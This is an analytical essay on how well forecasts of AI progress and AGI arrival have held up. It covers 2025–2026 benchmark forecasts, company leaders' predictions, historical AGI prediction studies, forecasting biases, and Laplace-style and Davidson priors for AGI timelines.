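In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He had a stake in the result, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and had joined LEAP that August. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He said his own forecasts had underestimated progress too.

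| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Median expert: 75%; public: 50% | Passed by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
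| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Recent forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of LEAP's experts gave a median forecast in which AI scored at least 90% by 2030, and AI passed that score about four years before then.

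Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate of the pace, but it is less than half the pace METR estimates for models released since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

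The same experts expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 is another 1.2 doublings, but spread over three or four years. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the experts seem to have expected progress to slow to a quarter of the earlier pace or less. On this question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with an 8-hour horizon by 2028.

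The median expert predicted a coding score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. This is weaker evidence that the forecast was too low than it looks, because, as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. Todd's later figure of 53% makes it more likely that the forecast was too low.

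The forecast for work tasks may have been too low only because forecasters were given a bad starting figure. LEAP told its panellists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the study behind that number gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's figures come from the same question, as seems likely, forecasters overestimated the growth in AI's share, expecting it to double from 2% to 4% when it rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

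Some groups of forecasters also did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Most of these errors were underestimates, like the ones Todd found, but the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" does not hold for every test in 2025.

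Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. A few months later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The AI forecasters underestimated AI too, even though AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

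### Jobs and the economy

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve therefore did not underestimate all of its effects. Someone who correctly predicted that an AI would score 94% on FrontierMath, and assumed that such an AI would quickly put many people out of work, would have been wrong about jobs.

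AI has, however, affected the economy through spending on data centres and computers. The LEAP paper cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that AI investment accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025, after allowing for what the economy would have done without it. This growth came from building AI, whereas the forecasts about output were mainly about the effects of using it.

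It is too early to score the larger predictions about jobs. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past growth continued.

### What company leaders said

Company leaders have made some of the earliest forecasts of AGI, and a few have come due.

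| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI and Tesla), May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Depends on the definition |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI will "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
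| Amodei, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

*The Prediction Reckoning* (Intelligibberish, 2026) recounts that Amodei made the claim about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He didn't say whose code he meant. AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025, but by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. His forecast was wrong if he meant all code, or right but early if he meant code in his own industry.

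Altman's statement that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 is hard to judge, partly because it was not quite a prediction. Companies did use agents for programming that year, but whether that counts as joining the workforce is a matter of opinion.

### Slightly early, or wrong four times in five?

Todd advises assuming that anything company leaders promise within six months will take six to 18 months. By that standard, they have been useful guides. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. In September 2026, it listed 11 public predictions, of which five had been settled and only one had come true.

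The two verdicts are compatible because they cover different claims and score them differently. The website picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which usually get attention by being extreme. Three of its four misses are claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei from the table above. The fourth dates from 2016, long before the period Todd reviewed. The one success comes from a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance above 16% and Christiano below 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer but had not said it would probably happen.

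AI Forecast Ledger also marks each claim as a hit or a miss at its deadline, while Todd asks how far off it was. The two methods give very different results for forecasts that were too slow.

| Forecast | Hit or miss at the deadline | Distance from events |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Miss | Up to a year early, by Todd's rule |
| Median expert: at least 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Hit | About four years too slow |
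| Superforecasters: at least $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 | Hit | At least five months too slow |

A site that logs only claims that AI will do something by a certain date leaves out the errors of forecasters who expected too little progress. Sceptics could have an equally poor record on a site that logged claims about what AI would not do by 2026.

A forecast's score also depends on what the grader measures. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't test his prediction, which was about how well AI reads scans.

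Five settled claims are also too few to establish a success rate. A forecaster who is right half the time would get one or none right out of five about 19% of the time. State of AI Report's *Predictions* scores 69 predictions that this annual review of the field made between 2018 and 2025. It gives an overall score of 57%, counting partial successes as half. Its editors avoid safe predictions because "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." A hit rate depends on how difficult the chosen claims are, so it means little without the list of claims.

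A leader who is only "slightly" early, in Todd's word, about next year's products could be many years early about AGI if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. Something forecast to take six months that takes 18 is a year late, having taken three times as long as predicted. In January 2025, Amodei forecast AI better than almost all humans by the end of 2027. If the same factor of three applied, those three years would become nine, and the date would move to the start of 2034. Nobody knows whether delays grow in proportion like this.

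### What the scores imply about AGI dates

Forecasters asked about the same kinds of progress still give very different dates for AGI. In spring 2026, LEAP defined AGI as a commercial AI that costs no more than five times as much as a person and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

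The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. That implies a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), rather than 50%, and a 50% chance sometime in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, expects superhuman AI about two decades sooner. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the group recently moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers, had a median of about 2031 for AGI at the end of 2024. Metaculus's definition requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so an AI without a body could meet LEAP's definition but not this one.

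The recent scores are a reason to take the earlier dates more seriously, but a series of fast results can seem more convincing than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of being in a "fast" world, where AI beats expectations on any given test 80% of the time, and an 80% chance of being in a "slow" world, where it does so 20% of the time. One surprising result raises the chance of the fast world to

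(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 50%

Five independent surprises would raise it to 99.6%. But FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench scores, time horizons and Olympiad results all improved largely because of the same advances in the same few models, so the five surprises are stronger evidence than one but much weaker than five independent ones.

The comparison between groups has a similar weakness. When progress is fast, the group that expects the fastest progress will look best, whether it judged the period well or always expects fast progress. Distinguishing the two requires periods when progress was slower than expected, and the past 18 months have included few.

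The institute compared the 2022 tournament participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of existential risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison did not cover dates for AGI, and most of the 38 questions were not about AI. Still, it gives no support to the idea that the people with the best recent scores are also right about the long run.

The tests also do not measure everything AGI requires. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is therefore a poor guide to anything that depends on laws, investors or public opinion, including whether governments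 slow development. Even for abilities, test results may be weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work, as Naam argued from the much shorter task lengths inside OpenAI and Google.

Doubts about tests can also go too far. Todd's forecast for unsolved mathematics was so low partly because he expected AI to do well on hard problems with known answers some time before it could produce new ideas. That gap was short in mathematics, but FrontierMath scores can't show whether it will be as short in other fields.

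The tournament's question about AGI, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. Both groups will get nearly perfect scores if he says no, but if he says yes, both will score badly and the superforecasters will do worse.

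## Why dates for AGI have been unreliable

Every date for AGI that has already passed was too early, while most of the recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too late. The best-known attempt to explain the early dates is a study from 2012. Two of its conclusions have since proved wrong, but its data are still useful.

### A study of 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. If a date was for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, they left it unchanged, because the list had about as many of one kind as the other.

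Predicted dates for AGI differed widely, often by fifty years, but about a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote. A popular explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too late to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered this clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) in that range, and concluded that AI experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

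Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this claim rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, in which exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who offered an argument counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

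Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. A preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead still appears in every group except the last. The table can't show which group is most accurate.

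Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed had a similar range of time horizons to the whole set. They inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year ones from 1990 and the 10-year ones from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the full set even if the way people predict hasn't changed, and a close match suggests that it has.

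AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. That could mean that forecasters ignore new evidence, but it could also be reasonable. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give it an even chance of arriving within 20 years. But this person must believe that decades of research have revealed nothing about how close AGI is.

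### Forecasts from before 2001

Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the early forecasts and read them in context, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but this took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

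The most notorious forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article made mistakes elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot was nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

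Most researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% expected it to take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that did one specialised job for a company.

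Readers at the time had good reasons to believe the early optimists about AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Some of them had designed computers or written pioneering programs, so they knew from experience what machines could do. They also divided the problem into parts and named several of the difficulties. Their forecast was badly wrong even though it had the usual signs of reliability.

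In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade because programs could not cope with ambiguity and context, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits. It would have been sensible at the time to trust the optimistic computer scientists over Dreyfus, but anyone who did would have been misled.

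### Judgement without feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when expert judgement deserves trust. Klein admired the intuition of fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, but they report agreeing most of the time. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to predict and people have long practice in it, with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for example, could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

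Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein thought that, for practical purposes, people could not predict long-term political events by intuition.

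Armstrong and Sotala listed conditions for good expert judgement and thought AGI dates clearly met only one, which is that people expect some errors and allow for them. Forecasters can't learn from repeated cases as a fire commander does, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Someone who predicts it in 20 years gets no clear feedback for 20 years. Researchers haven't agreed on what steps remain, so forecasters can't use experience to estimate each step separately.

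Feedback also helps only if the forecaster accepts it. Armstrong's volunteers assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and only 42% of their verdicts were favourable. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). A forecaster who believes the higher scores has little reason to change how they forecast.

Building an explicit model is one way to get more feedback. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people are inconsistent. A model can still be consistently wrong, as Cotra's was. But her model had separate inputs, so a reviewer could identify the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as the main error, which would be impossible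 with a date based on instinct.

Even a good forecasting model has trouble predicting new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from applying more work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought nobody could predict with any precision when that would happen. AGI may be harder to date than a mathematical proof, because mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power or test scores assumes that grind is enough, and needs to justify that assumption.

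### Who makes the predictions

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers building it. This can make the field's opinion look optimistic even if its members know no more than anyone else. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 equally well-informed students expect AGI within 20 years. If 10% of those 200 go into AGI research, and 1% of the other 800 do, the field gets 20 optimists and 8 others. About 71% of the field then expects AGI within 20 years, compared with 20% of all the students.

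AI Impacts looked for this selection effect in the 2012 data, using the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap of about two decades as roughly the largest effect that selection between the two groups could have. The true effect may be smaller, since AGI researchers might expect earlier dates because they know more. The bias still affects the public record, because these two groups made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000.

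Early dates also get more publicity. A claim that AGI will arrive in ten years is more surprising and worrying than a claim that it will take a century, so people are keener to make it and publishers to print it. Some late forecasts never appear. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books. The others will leave it out, so nobody will count their predictions. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, whose respondents answer whether or not they have something exciting to say, and estimates that these effects make the median public statement less than a decade too early.

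The 95 predictions are also not fully independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

None of this shows that the optimists are wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews names three people who staked their careers on AI, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought then that this was a bad bet but now writes that it paid off more than he could have imagined. These examples are also selected, since people notice the bets that succeeded, and Voss and Goertzel staked their careers on AGI too. But anyone who dismissed the optimists only because they were self-selected would have missed the most important development in the field.

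### Money, schedules and mortality

Commercial interest gives forecasters a reason to name early dates, since a founder can raise money more easily if the product seems close. The effect on the dates is hard to measure. The difference between public statements and surveys puts a rough upper limit of less than a decade on the combined effect of all publicity motives, including commercial ones. That estimate comes from a period when far less money depended on AGI, so the effect could be larger now. However, the company leaders in Todd's review were only slightly too optimistic, and their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no commercial interest.

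Concern for their reputations can lead researchers to predict later dates. By the 1980s, older AI researchers who remembered the failed promises were warning younger colleagues not to claim too much. A researcher who predicted AGI in ten years risked looking like a crank, and could avoid any professional risk by predicting it in 2100 instead.

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has overrun. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. Outsiders don't have the same bias, and Armstrong and Sotala note that managers often estimate the length of projects well if they aren't directly involved.

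The planning fallacy surely affected the people building AGI in the 2000s, but its usual errors are too small to explain how far off their dates were. If Voss's estimate of three to six years had overrun in the same proportion as the theses, his company would have had AGI by 2015 at the latest. His larger mistake was choosing parts that didn't lead to AGI. The planning fallacy also can't explain forecasts by people who weren't building anything.

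Another theory is that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and called it the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She had reportedly plotted predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each forecaster's date matched the year they would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept her data.

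The law fails when tested on AGI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held strictly, a 30-year-old would expect AGI about 30 years later than a 60-year-old would, so age and predicted waiting time would have a correlation close to −1. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation is −0.017, practically zero. The law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than AGI would.

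### Vague and shifting definitions

Vague wording makes it hard to tell what date a forecaster had in mind. Someone who says that AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "within about 100 years". But if an analyst treats the second statement as a range and takes its midpoint, the recorded dates are 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead took each statement to give the year by which AI would be more likely than not. This moved the mean date in its version of the data from 2046 to 2067, and the median from 2030 to 2037.

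The meaning of a forecast can also depend on its context. People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that depend on face-to-face contact.

The standard for success also changes. Some early AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. Hardly anyone thought so after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the original test was a bad one, although critics call abandoning it moving the goalposts. Forecasters who relied on that test could have predicted progress in chess correctly and still been wrong about when AGI would arrive.

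Such problems are common outside AI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. Such imprecision also deprives forecasters of the feedback they need to improve.

### Why recent forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his underestimates to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

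Predicting a growth rate between the slower and faster ones was a reasonable response to little data, since an unusually fast year often includes some luck. But small differences in doubling time produce large errors when growth is exponential. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold. A forecaster who expects the average number of doublings predicts about 5-fold growth per year, and after two years at the faster pace that forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4. The faster pace also had an identifiable cause, reasoning models and the training behind them, so there was less reason to expect it to fade.

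Todd's other mistake was to read test scores on a linear scale. If an AI's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months would take it to 12% after another two years, while doubling every six months would take it to 64%.

A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so forecasters often use the odds of a correct answer instead. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 4% means odds of 1 to 24, slightly more than twice as high. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the score reaches 42% after two years. This produces the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. A test can therefore seem almost impossible for years before scores rise quite suddenly from 10% to 90%, even though the underlying ability has improved steadily.

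Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Forecasters have several chances a year to find out what went wrong with their predictions of test scores, but not with their predictions of when AGI will arrive.

### Do past failures discredit present forecasts?

People have been wrongly predicting since the 1950s that AGI would come soon, but this is weaker evidence against new predictions than it is often taken to be. Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have been too early, including any made shortly before it happens, and no prediction can be shown to be too late. The record would therefore consist entirely of failures even a year before AGI arrived.

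Past failures count against the methods that produced them. Voss's and Goertzel's records are a good reason to doubt a new forecast that lists the parts of a mind and gives a date for assembling them. Their records are less relevant to a forecast based on measured trends, which has its own weaknesses.

The long wait is also evidence of a different kind, because it suggests that AGI is hard to build. An old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives a rough idea of how much this should lower a forecast. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is how many times it has risen before. His rule of succession is

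chance of success on the next trial = (S + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

where N is the number of trials so far and S the number of successes. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has never happened still gets some probability.

If AI research began in 1956 and each year since then counts as a failed trial, N is 70 and S is 0. The chance of AGI next year is 1/72. If next year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next five years fail is

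71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 71/76 ≈ 93.4%

which leaves 6.6% for AGI by the end of 2031. Seventy years of failure are a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in any particular five years, but they don't make it absurd.

The estimated probability can depend on how the forecaster divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 67% if the whole decade counts as one trial, but 52% if each year does. Their corrected formula gives the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, as 1 ÷ (1 + t/T), which is 50% in the earthquake example. For AGI, it gives a 6.7% chance of success in the next five years, almost the same as before, because after 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters.

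A bigger problem is that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The rule also ignores everything except the number of failures, so it would give the same 6.6% today even if no computer had ever learned to play chess.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

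Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of Laplace's rule but replaced the starting point. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at particular evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use some general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes, but nothing about how good AI has become. The forecaster chooses:

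- the chance of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
- when the trials began
- what counts as a trial

If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in k, and each year without AGI lowers it at the rate Davidson prefers, then after 70 such years the chance is 1 ÷ (k + 70) for the next year and 5 ÷ (k + 74) for the next five years. Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2.

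| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance in the five years to the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 6.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central choice) | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

Davidson chose the starting chance by comparing AGI with other achievements. He listed 11 ambitious goals that serious research fields had set and achieved, and the median one took 75 years. He also considered how rare it is for an invention to transform society, and how often notable mathematical conjectures are solved, which was about a 1 in 170 chance in any given year. These comparisons gave him a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He called all the comparisons fairly weak, and thought others could reasonably choose numbers that differed from his by a factor of three or more.

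A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, because AI research now involves far more people and computing power than in 1956. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, or each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase in computation contains about 231 increases of 1%, so years of rapid growth count for much more than years of slow growth. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation. When he combined all three and allowed a 10% starting chance that AGI is impossible, his estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

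A lower starting chance of success can give a higher forecast if AGI might be impossible, as Davidson pointed out in a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes early success likely, so 70 years of failure would raise the chance that AGI is impossible to about 95% and leave only a 0.4% chance of AGI in the next five years. If the same person had started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the failures would be much less surprising. The chance that AGI is impossible would rise only to 30%, and the five-year forecast would be 2%.

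Davidson also estimated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, his probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to about 4%, mostly because 8 years would remain instead of 16. The extra years without AGI would lower it only a little, because someone who always expected AGI to take a long time learns little from them.

All these figures leave out how capable AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, AI's capabilities are instead a reason to raise such estimates. By Bayes' rule, raising the table's 1.3% to 50% takes evidence that is about 74 times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2031 as if it won't. Starting from Laplace's 6.6%, a factor of 14 is enough. The rapid progress in mathematics and programming is more likely if AGI is close, but it would also occur if AI became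 superb at work a computer can check and then stalled on everything else. The more plausible that second possibility is, the less this progress should raise the estimate.

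## Whether existing methods can produce a first prototype by 2031

The strengths and failures of late-2026 systems give some idea of whether general ability is close or AI is about to stall on work that a computer can't check.

Developers build those systems with four methods. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict text, images and other data. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute then improve its answers. Agent software, a program around the model, gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it take many steps in a row.

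If better versions of these four methods are enough for a first prototype, its date depends on how fast they improve. If a fifth method is needed, the date also depends on when someone invents it, which is much harder to forecast.

### The 2011 list

The easiest standard to meet is the proto-AGI that Legg described in 2011. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022 but could not process sound. Current AI systems have every ability Legg listed.

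| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | GPT-5 earned half the marks for perceiving pictures and video in a 2025 assessment | Met |
| Basic sound processing | GPT-5 earned full marks for recognising speech, though none for rhythm | Met |
| Basic movement control | Gato could already control a robot arm | Met |
| Basic language abilities | Chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject | Far exceeded |
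| A range of simple problems, including new ones | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, works out unfamiliar games without instructions | Far exceeded |

Movement is the weakest item, though Legg asked only for basic control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars a notable exception.

The model that proves theorems doesn't also drive cars, and a stricter reader could object that one system should have all these abilities. There seems to be no basic obstacle to combining them, since Google's Gemini Robotics, released in 2025, adapted a general model for language and images to control robot arms.

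### Where AI is already ahead

Minimal AGI is a much higher standard, because a system fails Legg's test if it does worse than typical people on any cognitive task. Current systems do far better than typical people on some tasks.

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Armstrong and Sotala had chosen the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as their example of progress that needs insight as well as work and money.

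The best models can also finish software tasks that take people about a working week, and they have become good at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts.

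That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A 2.3-fold lead is 1.2 doublings, so on this trend AI matched the best human attempts less than four months earlier. The test covered only eight problems, all with measurable results.

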